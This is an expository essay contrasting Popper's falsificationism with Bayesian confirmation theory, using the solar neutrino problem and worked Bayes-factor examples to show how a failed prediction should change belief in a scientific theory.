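# Popperian Falsification and Bayesian Confirmation: How a Failed Prediction Should Change Belief in a Scientific Theory

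## What a failed prediction is, and two answers to it

Falsificationism and Bayesian confirmation theory are two accounts of how evidence should bear on a scientific theory. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) developed falsificationism. He held that scientists make progress by trying to refute their theories, and that no run of successes makes a theory probable. Bayesian confirmation theory, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives each theory a probability that evidence can raise or lower. The two accounts conflict directly when a prediction fails, meaning that scientists observe something other than what a theory led them to expect.

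### The missing neutrinos

In the 1960s the chemist Raymond Davis Jr. built a tank deep in a gold mine in Lead, South Dakota, and filled it with 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. He wanted to count neutrinos, particles that fusion in the Sun's core produces in huge numbers and that pass through almost everything. Very rarely, one would hit a chlorine atom in the fluid and turn it into radioactive argon. Every few months Davis and his colleagues extracted the argon, typically around 15 atoms out of more than $10^{30}$ in the tank, and counted it. The astrophysicist John Bahcall had calculated how much argon they should find, but the first results, in 1968, fell far short of his prediction.

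The shortfall remained after twenty years of checking both the prediction and the measurement. Bahcall (2004), in *Solar Neutrinos*, puts the predicted rate at 7.9 ± 0.9 and the observed rate at 2.1 ± 0.3, in units of one capture per second for every $10^{36}$ target atoms. The difference is about six times the combined uncertainty, so a low count by chance was not a serious explanation.

Popper's account mainly addresses whether the result refuted the accepted theory of how the Sun shines. The Bayesian account addresses how much less an astronomer should have believed the theory afterwards if it was not refuted. In 1968 it was not clear where the fault lay. According to Sanford Lab, the laboratory that now occupies the old mine, the experiment might have been wrong, or Bahcall's theory, or both. Bahcall himself did not write as if the theory had been refuted. In Scientific American (1969),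 he described astronomers as "somewhat puzzled" and proposed using the result to improve the picture of the Sun's interior.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, whose first results came out in June 2001, settled the matter. Neutrinos come in three types. The Sun makes only electron-neutrinos, and Davis's tank could detect only electron-neutrinos. Sudbury's tank held heavy water, in which some reactions register electron-neutrinos alone and others register all three types. If nothing happened to the neutrinos on their way from the Sun, the two counts should have agreed. The Nobel Prize's *The chameleons of space* (2015) reports that electron-neutrinos came to a third of the expected number, while the total for all three types was as expected. The neutrinos had changed type on the way. The solar theory was right, and the prediction had failed because it relied on a false assumption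 about neutrinos. Until then, Bahcall recalls, most physicists had suspected that the astronomers were wrong.

### What goes into a prediction

*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) gives a simpler example than the neutrino case. It begins with a universal law that a thread breaks whenever it carries a weight greater than its tensile strength. Popper adds two facts about a particular thread, which he calls initial conditions: its tensile strength is 1 lb, and it carries a weight of 2 lbs. The law and the conditions together entail that this thread will break. Neither entails it alone, because the law does not refer to this thread and the conditions do not refer to breaking.

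Now suppose the thread holds. Perhaps the law is false. But perhaps the label on the reel was wrong and the thread can bear 3 lbs, or the scale misread the weight, or the weight was resting on the table. Popper's tidy version leaves the scale and the table out, but any real test depends on claims of that sort. They are *auxiliary assumptions*: claims about instruments, conditions, other causes or calculation that a theory needs in order to yield a prediction. Write $T$ for the theory, $I$ for the initial conditions, $A$ for the auxiliary assumptions and $P$ for the prediction. Then the test has this form:

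$$(T \text{ and } I \text{ and } A) \text{ entail } P$$

$$P \text{ is false, so } (T \text{ and } I \text{ and } A) \text{ are not all true}$$

Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*, and it is perfectly valid. What it delivers is that at least one item in the bracket is false. It does not deliver that $T$ is false. Popper was explicit about this: by such an inference "we falsify the whole system", and logic alone does not pick out the guilty statement. (Finding it is Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem.)

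In Davis's experiment, $T$ was the theory that the Sun shines by fusing hydrogen, and $I$ included facts about the Sun, such as its mass and age. $A$ contained many assumptions, including that the chemists recovered nearly all the argon, that the neutrinos didn't change type on the way to Earth, and that the calculation was right about a very minor branch of the Sun's fusion reactions. The chemists tested the first assumption and recovered more than 90 percent of the argon. The minor branch mattered because most of the captures Bahcall predicted came from neutrinos emitted by boron-8, which is produced in only one in 5,000 completions of the main chain. The number of these neutrinos varies with roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's center, so a center just 5 percent cooler than the model's would cut them to about 28 percent of the predicted number ($0.95^{25} \approx 0.28$).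 Davis was detecting about 27 percent of the predicted total. A modest error in the central temperature could therefore have explained most of the discrepancy even if the fusion theory was true.

Which statements count as the theory and which as auxiliary depends on what the experimenter is testing. For example, an astronomer can use solar neutrinos to test the solar model while taking the particle physics for granted, and a particle physicist can use them to test the particle physics while taking the solar model for granted.

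A *failed prediction* is an accepted observation that a theory, together with its auxiliary assumptions, ruled out or made improbable. The observation must be accepted because Davis's count cannot conflict with anything until somebody judges it sound. The definition includes "made improbable" because a prediction of 7.9 ± 0.9 makes 2.1 very surprising but does not strictly exclude it.

### Contradicting a law and proving one

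The step from "the thread held" to "something in the bracket is false" is deductive, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Induction goes from particular observations to a general claim, and the claim can be false even if all the observations are true. For example, someone who has seen many white swans may conclude that all swans are white, but the next one may be black.

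*A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of Popper's book, sets out the difficulty of justifying induction, which goes back to David Hume. We could try to justify inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones with a general principle, but we would then need a reason to believe the principle. If the reason is that it has worked so far, that is another induction, which needs a further principle, and so on without end. Popper concluded that science should do without induction altogether. Most philosophers have found that too drastic, but few would claim to have a conclusive answer to Hume.

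Some general claims can be checked case by case because they cover a finite list. "No human being now alive is more than eight feet tall", which is close to one of Popper's examples, could be checked person by person with enough time. A law of nature covers every place and every time, so no finite set of observations entails it. One observation can contradict it, though, because "here is a black swan" and "all swans are white" cannot both be true. Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry.

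The asymmetry is between statements, so it doesn't help us decide whether the bird was really a swan, or really black and not just covered in soot.

### Belief as a number

Bayesians assume that people hold beliefs more or less firmly, and that a number between 0 and 1 can represent how firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the view that an ideally rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The *prior* $P(H)$ is the probability she gives a hypothesis $H$ before considering some evidence $E$. The *posterior* $P(H \mid E)$ is the probability she gives it afterwards. The *likelihood* $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

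The likelihood and the posterior are easy to confuse, and the encyclopedia's two figures for the same deaths show how much that can matter. About 57 percent of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8 percent of Americans in that age group died that year.

Bayes' theorem connects the two quantities, and the derivation is short. The probability that $H$ and $E$ are both true equals $P(H)\,P(E \mid H)$. It also equals $P(E)\,P(H \mid E)$. Set these equal, divide by $P(E)$, and split $P(E)$ into the case where $H$ is true and the case where it is false:

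$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\text{not-}H)\,P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

Imagine an astronomer in 1968, with made-up numbers. $H$ is the solar theory, and she gives it a prior of 0.5. $E$ is Davis's low count. If the solar theory is right, a count that low means something else has gone wrong, in the tank or with the neutrinos, and she puts the chance of that at 0.2. If the solar theory is wrong, she puts the chance of such a low count at 0.6. Her posterior is

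$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25$$

Her confidence in the theory has halved. The same sum is often easier in *odds*, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The last fraction is the *Bayes factor*, the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under another. Here it is 0.2/0.6, or one third. Her odds go from 1:1 to 1:3, which is a probability of 0.25 again. A colleague who started at 0.9, or odds of 9:1, and accepts the same likelihoods ends at 3:1, or 0.75. Davis's count multiplies both their odds by one third, though they still disagree about the Sun.

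Both astronomers became less confident in the solar theory, even though it was true. Neither made a mistake. Given what they knew, a low count was more likely if the theory was false, and Bayes' theorem is only a rule for responding consistently to the evidence people have.

### The usual summary, and what is wrong with it

Popper published *Logik der Forschung* in Vienna in the autumn of 1934. The English version, which he prepared with two co-translators, followed in 1959 with new footnotes and appendices. Two early landmarks on the Bayesian side are *Theory of Probability* (1939) by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) by the statistician I. J. Good. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, credits Jeffreys with treating the Bayes factor as the basic measure of evidence, and Good with using its logarithm so that independent pieces of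 evidence add. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach presented the Bayesian case to philosophers in *Scientific Reasoning: The Bayesian Approach* (1989). Costa also thinks that writers have rarely spelled out the connection between Popper and the Bayesians, which seems a little unfair to Howson and Urbach, who challenge Popper directly.

In popular accounts, Popper holds that one failed prediction refutes a theory, while a Bayesian holds that it lowers belief in the theory by degrees. 1000-Word Philosophy's introductory article *Karl Popper and Falsificationism* (2014) explains that falsifying a general statement uses deduction, which "can provide conclusive proof". *Popper's Deductivism*, a teaching page at California State University, Sacramento, introduces an extract from Popper by saying that scientists may only corroborate hypotheses or "decisively refute" them. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific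 virtues* attributes to Popper a logical view on which the irregular orbit of Uranus should have left astronomers "infinitely certain" that Newton's theory was false.

The slogan roughly describes the Bayesians' view but misrepresents Popper's, as the book these summaries discuss shows. Popper wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced," because someone can always say that the experimental results are unreliable, or that the discrepancy is only apparent and will disappear as understanding improves. He added that defenders of Newton had often used both arguments against Einstein. By 1959 he had inserted a footnote complaining that readers had "constantly misinterpreted" him as believing in conclusive falsifiability. The mistake persists in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which says that "Popper was wrong" and then makes a point he would have agreed with,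 that an apparent conflict with observation may come from a bad auxiliary assumption or a faulty instrument.

Popper would have disagreed with the Bayesians about what a successful prediction shows. *Scientific Confirmation*, a chapter of course notes from the London School of Economics, takes his main thesis to be that evidence never confirms a theory inductively. A theory that survives severe tests earns *corroboration*, which is an appraisal of how well it has stood up so far. Popper insisted that corroboration is not the probability that the theory is true, so he would have objected to the astronomer's 0.5 even before Davis counted any atoms.

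Popper distinguished two ideas that the slogan combines. *Falsifiability* is a logical property of theories that rule out some possible observations. *Falsification* is a decision, under methodological rules, to treat a theory as refuted. Davis's result could not force anyone to make that decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's rules let scientists keep a theory after a failed prediction and change an auxiliary assumption instead, provided that the change leads to new predictions that could turn out false. The proposal that neutrinos change type met that condition. It implied that a detector sensitive to all three types would find the full number, and the Sudbury experiment could have shown that to be false.

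## What Popper meant by falsification

In the neutrino case, physicists had to choose what to give up. Popper wanted rules for such choices, and *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* presents some logic that leads to them. Section numbers below refer to that book.

### The inference (section 18)

Popper writes the modus tollens of the thread example with one letter, $t$, for the whole system of theories and initial conditions, and $p$ for the prediction. With a dot for "and" and a bar for "not", it is

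$$((t \to p)\cdot \bar{p}) \to \bar{t}$$

The conclusion denies $t$ as a whole, which is Duhem's problem again.

Popper makes two qualifications that summaries tend to leave out. First, a failed prediction does not count against parts of the system that the prediction did not depend on. For example, Bahcall's calculation used no theory of sunspots, so Davis's count had no bearing on sunspots. Second, scientists can sometimes blame a particular hypothesis. Suppose a well-tested law follows from a new, more general hypothesis, which has other consequences that nobody has tested. If one of those fails while the old law keeps passing its tests, Popper thinks we may well blame the new hypothesis alone. Beyond that, he relies mostly on the investigator's "scientific instinct", which he warns can mislead. Einstein made his advance by changing the concept of simultaneity, which had seemed too obvious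 to be wrong.

### Potential falsifiers (sections 21 and 28)

For Popper, a report can contradict a theory only if it has the logical form of a *basic statement*, which says that an observable event of some kind is happening at a particular place and time. An example is "There is a raven in this region." A universal law never entails a basic statement by itself. "All swans are white" and "all swans are black" would both be true if there were no swans, so neither can entail that there is a swan anywhere. But a law can contradict a basic statement, so Popper uses basic statements to falsify laws.

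In the thread example, the law and the initial conditions $r$ (strength 1 lb, load 2 lbs) entail $p$, that the thread breaks. The statement $r \cdot \bar{p}$, that a thread with a strength of 1 lb is carrying 2 lbs unbroken, contradicts the law by itself because it includes the initial conditions. This doesn't remove the worry about the label on the reel, since anyone who accepts the statement has also accepted the label.

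A theory is falsifiable if it divides all possible basic statements, true and false, into two non-empty classes: those it contradicts, which are its *potential falsifiers*, and those it permits. For example, one law might say that all planets move in circles. A circle runs through any three points that are not in a straight line, so three sightings of a planet will not normally contradict the law, but a fourth position off that circle would. A statement that a planet occupied four positions not on one circle is a potential falsifier even if no planet ever does this, so we can tell that the law is falsifiable without observing any planets. "There are white ravens somewhere" has no potential falsifiers, because no report about particular places could contradict it.

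### When to accept a falsification (sections 8, 20 and 22)

Although one accepted basic statement that contradicts a theory is logically enough to refute it, Popper says that "a few stray basic statements" will hardly lead us to reject the theory. His reason is that physicists know of effects that appear in a laboratory, sometimes repeatedly, and then vanish for good. He calls these "occult effects" and thinks no serious physicist would publish one as a discovery.

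Popper requires a reproducible effect. Someone must propose a low-level hypothesis that describes the effect, which he calls a *falsifying hypothesis*, and it must pass tests of its own. In Davis's case, a single extraction that yielded too little argon would have been a stray report. The falsifying hypothesis would be that a chlorine tank of this kind, deep underground, regularly captures neutrinos at well under half of Bahcall's predicted rate. This hypothesis generalises only about such tanks, and it could turn out to be false.

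The biologist J. H. Woodger asked Popper how many times an effect has to be reproduced. Popper replied that in some cases it need not be reproduced even once. Suppose someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which would contradict the law that all ravens are black. Anybody can go and look. If a visitor is told that the ravens have died, he can still question witnesses and examine documents before accepting or rejecting the report. The requirement is that other people can test the claim, usually by repeating the experiment, so "reproducible" is a slightly misleading word for it.

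In Section 20, Popper gives rules against making excuses for a theory that fails a test. Scientists must either accept a testable experiment or reject it in the light of counter-experiments, so they can't dismiss a result just by calling the experimenter incompetent. They may disregard a bare promise that someone will one day derive the awkward result from the theory. They may not quietly change what their terms mean, and any hypothesis they add to rescue a theory must make the system more testable. Popper's supreme rule is that the other rules must not protect any scientific statement against falsification.

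The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, describes a case that does not fit these rules easily. In 1925 Dayton Miller, then president of the American Physical Society, reported that he had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. His result, if correct, meant that special relativity was wrong. Popper liked to recall that Einstein at once agreed to give up the theory if others substantiated the result. Einstein did write something to that effect, but he also wrote that there was practically no chance that Miller was right, and he advised his readers to bet against him.

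Later tests contradicted Miller's result, and Popper cites the episode as an example of an effect that others could not reproduce. The rule in section 22 entitled Einstein to wait, since nobody had yet corroborated the falsifying hypothesis, but it does not explain his confidence. He had technical reasons for thinking the experiment was very likely wrong. Popper's rules allow such a judgment only as a guess that helps the scientist choose what to test next.

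### Deciding what was observed (sections 29 and 30)

A falsifying hypothesis rests on accepted basic statements, and Popper holds that scientists accept these by decision. Any basic statement has further testable consequences. If Davis's team reports 15 argon atoms, a doubter can check the counter, then the sample used to check the counter, and so on. There is no logical end to this testing, so scientists stop, for the time being, at statements that are easy to test and that different investigators are likely to accept. If the investigators disagree, they keep testing.

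The German philosopher Jakob Fries had argued that we can only accept statements dogmatically, justify them by other statements without end, or justify them by perceptual experience. Popper admits to a little of each. The accepted statements are harmless dogmas, because anyone can test them again. The chain of tests is endless in principle, but nobody is trying to prove anything with it. Experiences cause scientists to accept a statement, but the statement cannot be justified by experience, "no more than by thumping the table".

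Many readers have found the last part hard to accept. If seeing the counter register 15 atoms does not justify the report that it registered 15 atoms, it is unclear why scientists should look. Popper can reply that looking is part of a procedure that aims at the truth, but this seems to concede that reports made by looking are more likely to be true than reports made by guessing.

Another, practical worry is that scientists could reject whatever reports they find inconvenient. Popper himself had made this complaint against Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle, who allowed scientists to delete an observation report that clashed with their system but gave no rules for when they could. Without such rules, Popper says, any system can be defended. His own rule is that anyone who doubts a report must put forward a contrary statement and explain how to test it, and that describing their feelings of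 doubt does not help.

Popper compares accepting a basic statement to a jury reaching a verdict. The jury answers a question of fact, following a procedure designed to get at the truth, and the judge combines the verdict with the law to reach a judgment. The verdict is not true just because the jury reached it, and a court can quash it later. The jury does not decide what the law is. Popper uses this point to distinguish his view from that of the conventionalists, philosophers who thought scientists choose their general laws by agreement, mainly for simplicity. On Popper's account, scientists agree only about particular events, such as how much argon was in the tank. They then use logic to check whether the theory is consistent with what they accepted.

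Popper ends the chapter by comparing science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles when they are firm enough to carry the structure for now, even though they haven't reached solid ground.

### What "decisive" can mean

People who call a falsification decisive might mean different things. Popper claims that the inference is logically valid and that scientists should treat the matter as closed, but he denies that we can be certain the theory is false.

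Popper holds that the step from accepted basic statements to the falsity of the system is logically valid. He also treats a falsification as final in practice, writing in section 82 that "we regard an inter-subjectively testable falsification as final", provided it is well tested. "Inter-subjectively testable" means that different people can test it. He thinks a falsification can't be certain, because the basic statements might be wrong.

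A falsification can be final and still open to challenge by anyone, because it is final only while the observation reports behind it remain accepted. Popper says that new evidence can turn a positive appraisal of a theory into a negative one "but not vice versa". No added basic statement can remove a contradiction, so he is right unless scientists withdraw a statement they had accepted. In the neutrino case the reports held up, so the system that Davis tested, including the assumption that neutrinos keep their type, has been refuted since 1968. The solar theory survived because it was only one part of that system.

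Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who built his account of science on probability, objected in 1935 that no refutation can be purely deductive. As Norton reports the argument, the evidence against a theory is only probable, and anyone who accepts the refutation has to take this into account. Popper answered objections of this kind in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, a 1953 lecture. He says they mix up two levels. At the level of logic, a single statement about the orbit of Mercury can contradict Kepler's laws, but no number of such statements can prove them. At the other level, we may hesitate to accept any statement, even the simplest observation.

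Popper seems right that doubts about the observation don't remove the asymmetry between contradicting a law and proving it. Reichenbach also seems right that a scientist can't decide whether to drop a theory from this asymmetry alone. She also needs to judge how far to trust the observation. Popper gives her a procedure for testing it further, but no way to say how doubtful it still is.

### Corroboration and risky predictions (section 82)

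Popper later described corroboration as a brief report on a theory's tests and their severity. The report applies only to a particular time, because it depends on which basic statements scientists have accepted by then. A theory can be well corroborated one year and refuted the next, even though its truth or falsity has not changed.

A theory gains no corroboration just by being consistent with the evidence, because it is easy to invent theories that fit whatever is already known. Corroboration also depends on more than the number of successes. Popper compares "all crows are black" with the claim that the charge on the electron has the value that the physicist Robert Millikan measured. He considers Millikan's claim better corroborated, even though people have observed black crows far more often than they have measured the electron's charge. A claim that gives one exact number is wrong if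 the true value is any other number, so each measurement is a serious chance for it to fail. Popper also gives the first few successes more weight than later ones of the same kind, but a success in a new field can count for a lot.

The idea goes back to Vienna in 1919. In his lecture, Popper recalls working with children in the clinics of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once told Adler about a case that did not seem to fit this theory. Adler analysed it easily, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

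Popper imagines two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud can say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. A follower of Adler can say that both felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. The theories' admirers thought this was a strength, but he came to think it was a weakness, because a theory that fits every possible case gains no support from fitting the actual one.

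Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the Sun bends passing starlight, so that stars near the Sun appear to shift slightly outward. Astronomers can check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one taken at night. Whatever we make of the photographs from the 1919 eclipse, they could have shown no shift, and that would have counted against the theory. Popper concluded that confirmations count only when they come from *risky* predictions, which we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory.

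Popper admits in a footnote that he has simplified the case. About half of the shift follows from classical physics if light consists of particles, so a well-informed Newtonian could have expected the stars to shift somewhat. Distinguishing the full shift from half of it is still a real test, but it requires more precise measurements from the photographs.

Norton finds a deeper problem. To call a prediction risky, we have to know what we "should have expected" without the new theory, and this looks like the kind of rational expectation about the future that Popper says evidence cannot support. A defender of Popper could reply that the expectation is only a deduction from the older theory. Newton's physics entails one result and Einstein's another, and we can see that they differ without induction. This reply works for the eclipse but less well where there is no older theory. Even for the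 eclipse, it shows only that the two theories disagree. To say that Einstein's prediction would *probably* have failed if his theory were false, we need a view about which results were likely.

### Refuted theories that stay in use

Newton's theory of gravitation gets Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds a century. The error takes more than eight thousand years to reach one degree, but physicists accept it as real, and general relativity accounts for it. By Popper's rules, this refutes Newton's theory. Engineers still use the theory every day, with good reason, so falsification can seem much less important than Popper thought.

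Popper gives part of an answer in section 85. A theory that replaces a well-corroborated one must contain the old theory, or at least a good approximation to it. Einstein's theory gives nearly the same results as Newton's where gravity is weak and speeds are low. Refuting a theory shows that it is not exactly true, but doesn't show how far wrong it is.

In the 1960s he tried to say more, with the idea of *truthlikeness* (he called it verisimilitude), which is how close a theory comes to the whole truth. Every theory has true consequences, and a false theory has false ones as well. Write $A_T$ and $A_F$ for the true and false consequences of a theory $A$. Popper proposed that $B$ is closer to the truth than $A$ when

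$$A_T \subseteq B_T \quad\text{and}\quad B_F \subseteq A_F$$

and at least one of these pairs is not equal. In words, $B$ has every true consequence that $A$ has and no false consequence that $A$ lacks, and it does strictly better somewhere.

The definition fails on simple cases. The Sun has eight planets, so someone who says nine is surely closer to the truth than someone who says twenty. But "there are twenty" entails that the number is even, which is true, and "there are nine" does not. So the true consequences of one claim do not include those of the other, and the definition cannot rank them.

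In 1974 the philosophers Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that the trouble is completely general. Suppose $B$ is false and is closer to the truth than $A$. Since $B$ is false, it has some false consequence $f$, and by the definition $f$ is a consequence of $A$ too. There are two ways for $B$ to do strictly better:

- $B$ has a true consequence $g$ that $A$ lacks. Then "$f$ and $g$" is a false consequence of $B$, so it must also be a consequence of $A$. But then $A$ entails $g$ after all.
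- $A$ has a false consequence $h$ that $B$ lacks. Then $A$ entails "either $f$ is false or $h$ is true". This is a true statement, because $f$ is false, so $B$ must entail it as well. But $B$ also entails $f$, and so it entails $h$ after all.

Either way there is a contradiction, so under the definition no false theory can be closer to the truth than any other theory. If general relativity is also false in some detail, as most physicists suspect because it fits badly with quantum theory, then the definition cannot rank it closer to the truth than Newton's theory, which was the comparison Popper most wanted to make.

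Popper accepted the proof but kept the idea of truthlikeness. Other philosophers have proposed better definitions, though none has won general agreement. The failure of Popper's definition does limited damage to falsification itself, because we can say how far wrong Newton's theory is about Mercury without a general theory of truthlikeness. It matters more if we want to know whether a long series of refutations has brought science as a whole nearer to the truth.

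### Relying on a theory tomorrow

Salmon's *Rational Prediction* (1981) opens with a physicist on an aeroplane who told a boy that a helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet the physicist a miniature bottle of Scotch that it wouldn't, and she lost. Salmon uses the story to show that people make predictions for different reasons. A prediction might satisfy the boy's curiosity, test a theory, or guide a decision, such as whether to take the bet. A false prediction can be very useful for testing a theory, but not for someone who has bet on it.

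Popper's account deals well with testing, but Salmon argues that it has nothing to offer someone who has to act. Past observations alone do not imply anything about the future. To make a prediction, we also need a general law, and infinitely many laws fit everything observed so far. Under one such law, helium balloons move forward in accelerating planes until the end of this year and backward after that. This law has passed every test that the ordinary one has. Popper tells us to prefer the better corroborated theory, but he insists that corroboration is only a report on past performance and "could not be used to predict future performance". If so, Salmon says, it gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another as a guide to the future.

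Popper's colleague John Watkins replied that someone who has to choose should take the better corroborated hypothesis, "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that the person could also flip a coin, or count the letters in each hypothesis and take the shorter one. Those are bad methods, but Watkins needs to explain why his is better. Popper's own reply was that nothing is more rational than critical discussion, which is the method of science. Salmon answered that if no method has any justification, critical discussion is no more rational than believing fortune cookies.

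Popper's most careful reply separates relying on a theory from preferring one. He says we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that it is true, but since we have to act, we should prefer the best-tested one. In 1972 he called this preference "risky but rational". Salmon asks what the best-tested theory is best for. It may be the best explanation we have, but if severe tests give no information about the future, it is hard to see why it should be the best one to bet on.

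Popper also addresses the uniformity of nature in section 79 of his book, where he makes holding at all times and places part of the definition of a law of nature. On this definition, a rule about balloons that changes at the end of the year is not a law. But this doesn't help the passenger, who wants to know what the balloon will do, because a decision about which statements to call laws is not evidence about balloons. Popper also says that he believes in regularities in nature and that practical action is hardly conceivable without this faith. Salmon suspects that Popper relies on this faith where everyone else relies on induction, and this seems right.

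Norton applies the objection to climate forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its findings degrees of confidence and probability because governments need to know how far to trust them. Telling governments only that the models have survived testing so far would not meet that need, unless surviving tests is a reason to expect the models to be right about the coming decades. Popper could say that scientific bodies are wrong to describe their findings in terms of confidence and probability, but he would still have to tell governments what to do.

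The same question arises when an engineer uses Newton's theory to calculate the load on a bridge. A follower of Popper can say that she is relying on Einstein's theory, which is unrefuted and implies that Newton's errors are negligible for bridges. This is a good answer to the complaint that she is using a refuted theory, but it assumes that Einstein's theory will hold for the bridge tomorrow. The theory's record of passing severe tests is a reason to think so only if past success is some guide to the future.

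## How Bayes' theorem treats a failed prediction

Popper denied that a theory's record in tests makes it more probable. Bayesians think it can, and they use the odds form of Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a success or a failure should change their belief.

In an example with invented numbers, a chemist assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to a theory that implies a new compound becomes magnetic when it is cold enough. If the theory is true, she thinks a cooled sample will be magnetic with probability 0.95. The other 0.05 allows for an impure sample or a thermometer that reads too low. If the theory is false, she puts the probability at 0.4, since the sample may still be magnetic for some other reason.

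She cools the sample and it is not magnetic. Write $T$ for the theory and $F$ for this failure. The Bayes factor, $P(F \mid T)/P(F \mid \text{not-}T)$, is 0.05/0.6, so her odds become

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.05}{0.6} = \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{7}{36}$$

Odds of 7:36 correspond to a probability of 7/43, or about 0.16. If the sample had been magnetic, the Bayes factor would have been 0.95/0.4, or 2.375, and her belief would have risen to about 0.85. A second failure, if independent of the first, would multiply the odds by 1/12 again and lower her belief to about 0.016.

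### Refutation as a limiting case

Suppose the chemist had been certain that the sample would be magnetic if the theory was true. Then $P(F \mid T)$ and the Bayes factor would both be zero, and so would her posterior, whatever her prior (short of complete certainty). This is modus tollens again, written in probabilities. If $P(F \mid T)$ is above zero, the Bayes factor is too, and the theory keeps some of its probability.

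Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, illustrates the difference with three hypotheses about ravens: that every raven is black, that each raven has a one-half chance of being black, and that no raven is black. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/3. A single black raven reduces the probability of the last to zero. The probability of the one-half hypothesis stays at 1/3 after that raven, then falls to 1/5 after a second and 1/9 after a third. After ten it is below one in a thousand, but no number of black ravens will reduce it to zero.

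A hypothesis with probability zero can never recover, because zero times any Bayes factor is still zero. Popper was more lenient, since he let scientists withdraw an observation report and with it the falsification. Bayesians therefore have good reason to assign zero probabilities sparingly. In the chemist's case, the probability of zero applies to the theory combined with the assumptions that the sample was pure and the thermometer accurate. The theory by itself still has a probability of 0.16. Even the zero for the combination assumes that she is certain the sample was not magnetic.

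*Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions* (Alamino, 2019) defines a hypothesis as falsifiable if some possible result would rule it out with certainty. By this definition, a falsifiable hypothesis must give some possible result a likelihood of zero. Bahcall's prediction, read as a bell curve, gives every count a likelihood above zero, though a count far enough from the predicted value can make the hypothesis arbitrarily improbable.

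### Failing twice

The figure of 0.016 depended on the second failure being independent of the first. Suppose the chemist instead repeats the test the next morning with the same sample and thermometer. If her theory is true, the sample or thermometer was probably faulty yesterday and probably still is, so she might now put the chance of another failure at 0.8 instead of 0.05. If her theory is false, yesterday's result suggests that the compound isn't magnetic, so she might put the chance at 0.9. The Bayes factor for the second failure is 0.8/0.9, and her belief falls from 0.16 to 0.15.

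Davis's tank had the same limitation. Every extraction relied on the assumption that neutrinos keep their type, so more extractions could not test it.

Repeating the test in a second laboratory, with a fresh sample and a different thermometer, would be much more informative. If the theory is true, the chance of a failure there is again about 0.05. If the theory is false, the chance is now higher than 0.6, because the first failure raised the probability of rival theories on which the compound is not magnetic. If we take that chance to be 0.9, a second failure has a Bayes factor of 1/18 and lowers her belief to about 0.011.

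Even when a prediction fails in separate laboratories, the effects of those failures on the theory's odds usually cannot simply be multiplied, as they are in the textbook calculation. The statistician I. J. Good notes in *Weight of Evidence* that this simple rule needs the results to be independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. That usually requires the hypothesis and its negation each to be a "simple" statistical hypothesis, meaning one that fixes a definite probability for every result. "The theory is false" rarely does this, because it covers many different rivals.

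### What to expect before the test

Before cooling the sample, the chemist thinks it will be magnetic with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785. If it is, her belief will rise by about 0.15. If it isn't, her belief will fall by about 0.54. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible posteriors average out to her prior:

$$0.785 \times 0.847 + 0.215 \times 0.163 \approx 0.7$$

This is no accident of the numbers. Either the theory is true and the test succeeds, or the theory is true and the test fails, so with $S$ for success

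$$P(T) = P(T \mid S)\,P(S) + P(T \mid F)\,P(F)$$

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It implies that a result someone is nearly sure of can change their belief only a little. The chemist thought success about 3.7 times as probable as failure, so failure has to move her belief about 3.7 times as far as success does for the average to stay at 0.7.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the witch trials in a 1631 book. Accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, because witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. These cannot both be evidence of guilt, since if a good life raises the probability that the accused is a witch, a wicked life must lower it. Popper made the same kind of complaint about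 Adler, and Bayesians can endorse it without accepting the rest of Popper's philosophy.

The test is useful even though the chemist expects no change on average, because she doesn't know whether her theory is true. If it is true, the test will leave her at 0.81 on average, and if it is false, at 0.44. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* uses a diagram to show that the probability a hypothesis gains in expectation when it is true equals the probability it loses when its rival is true. With unequal priors, as here, the gain and loss balance only after weighting them by 0.7 and 0.3.

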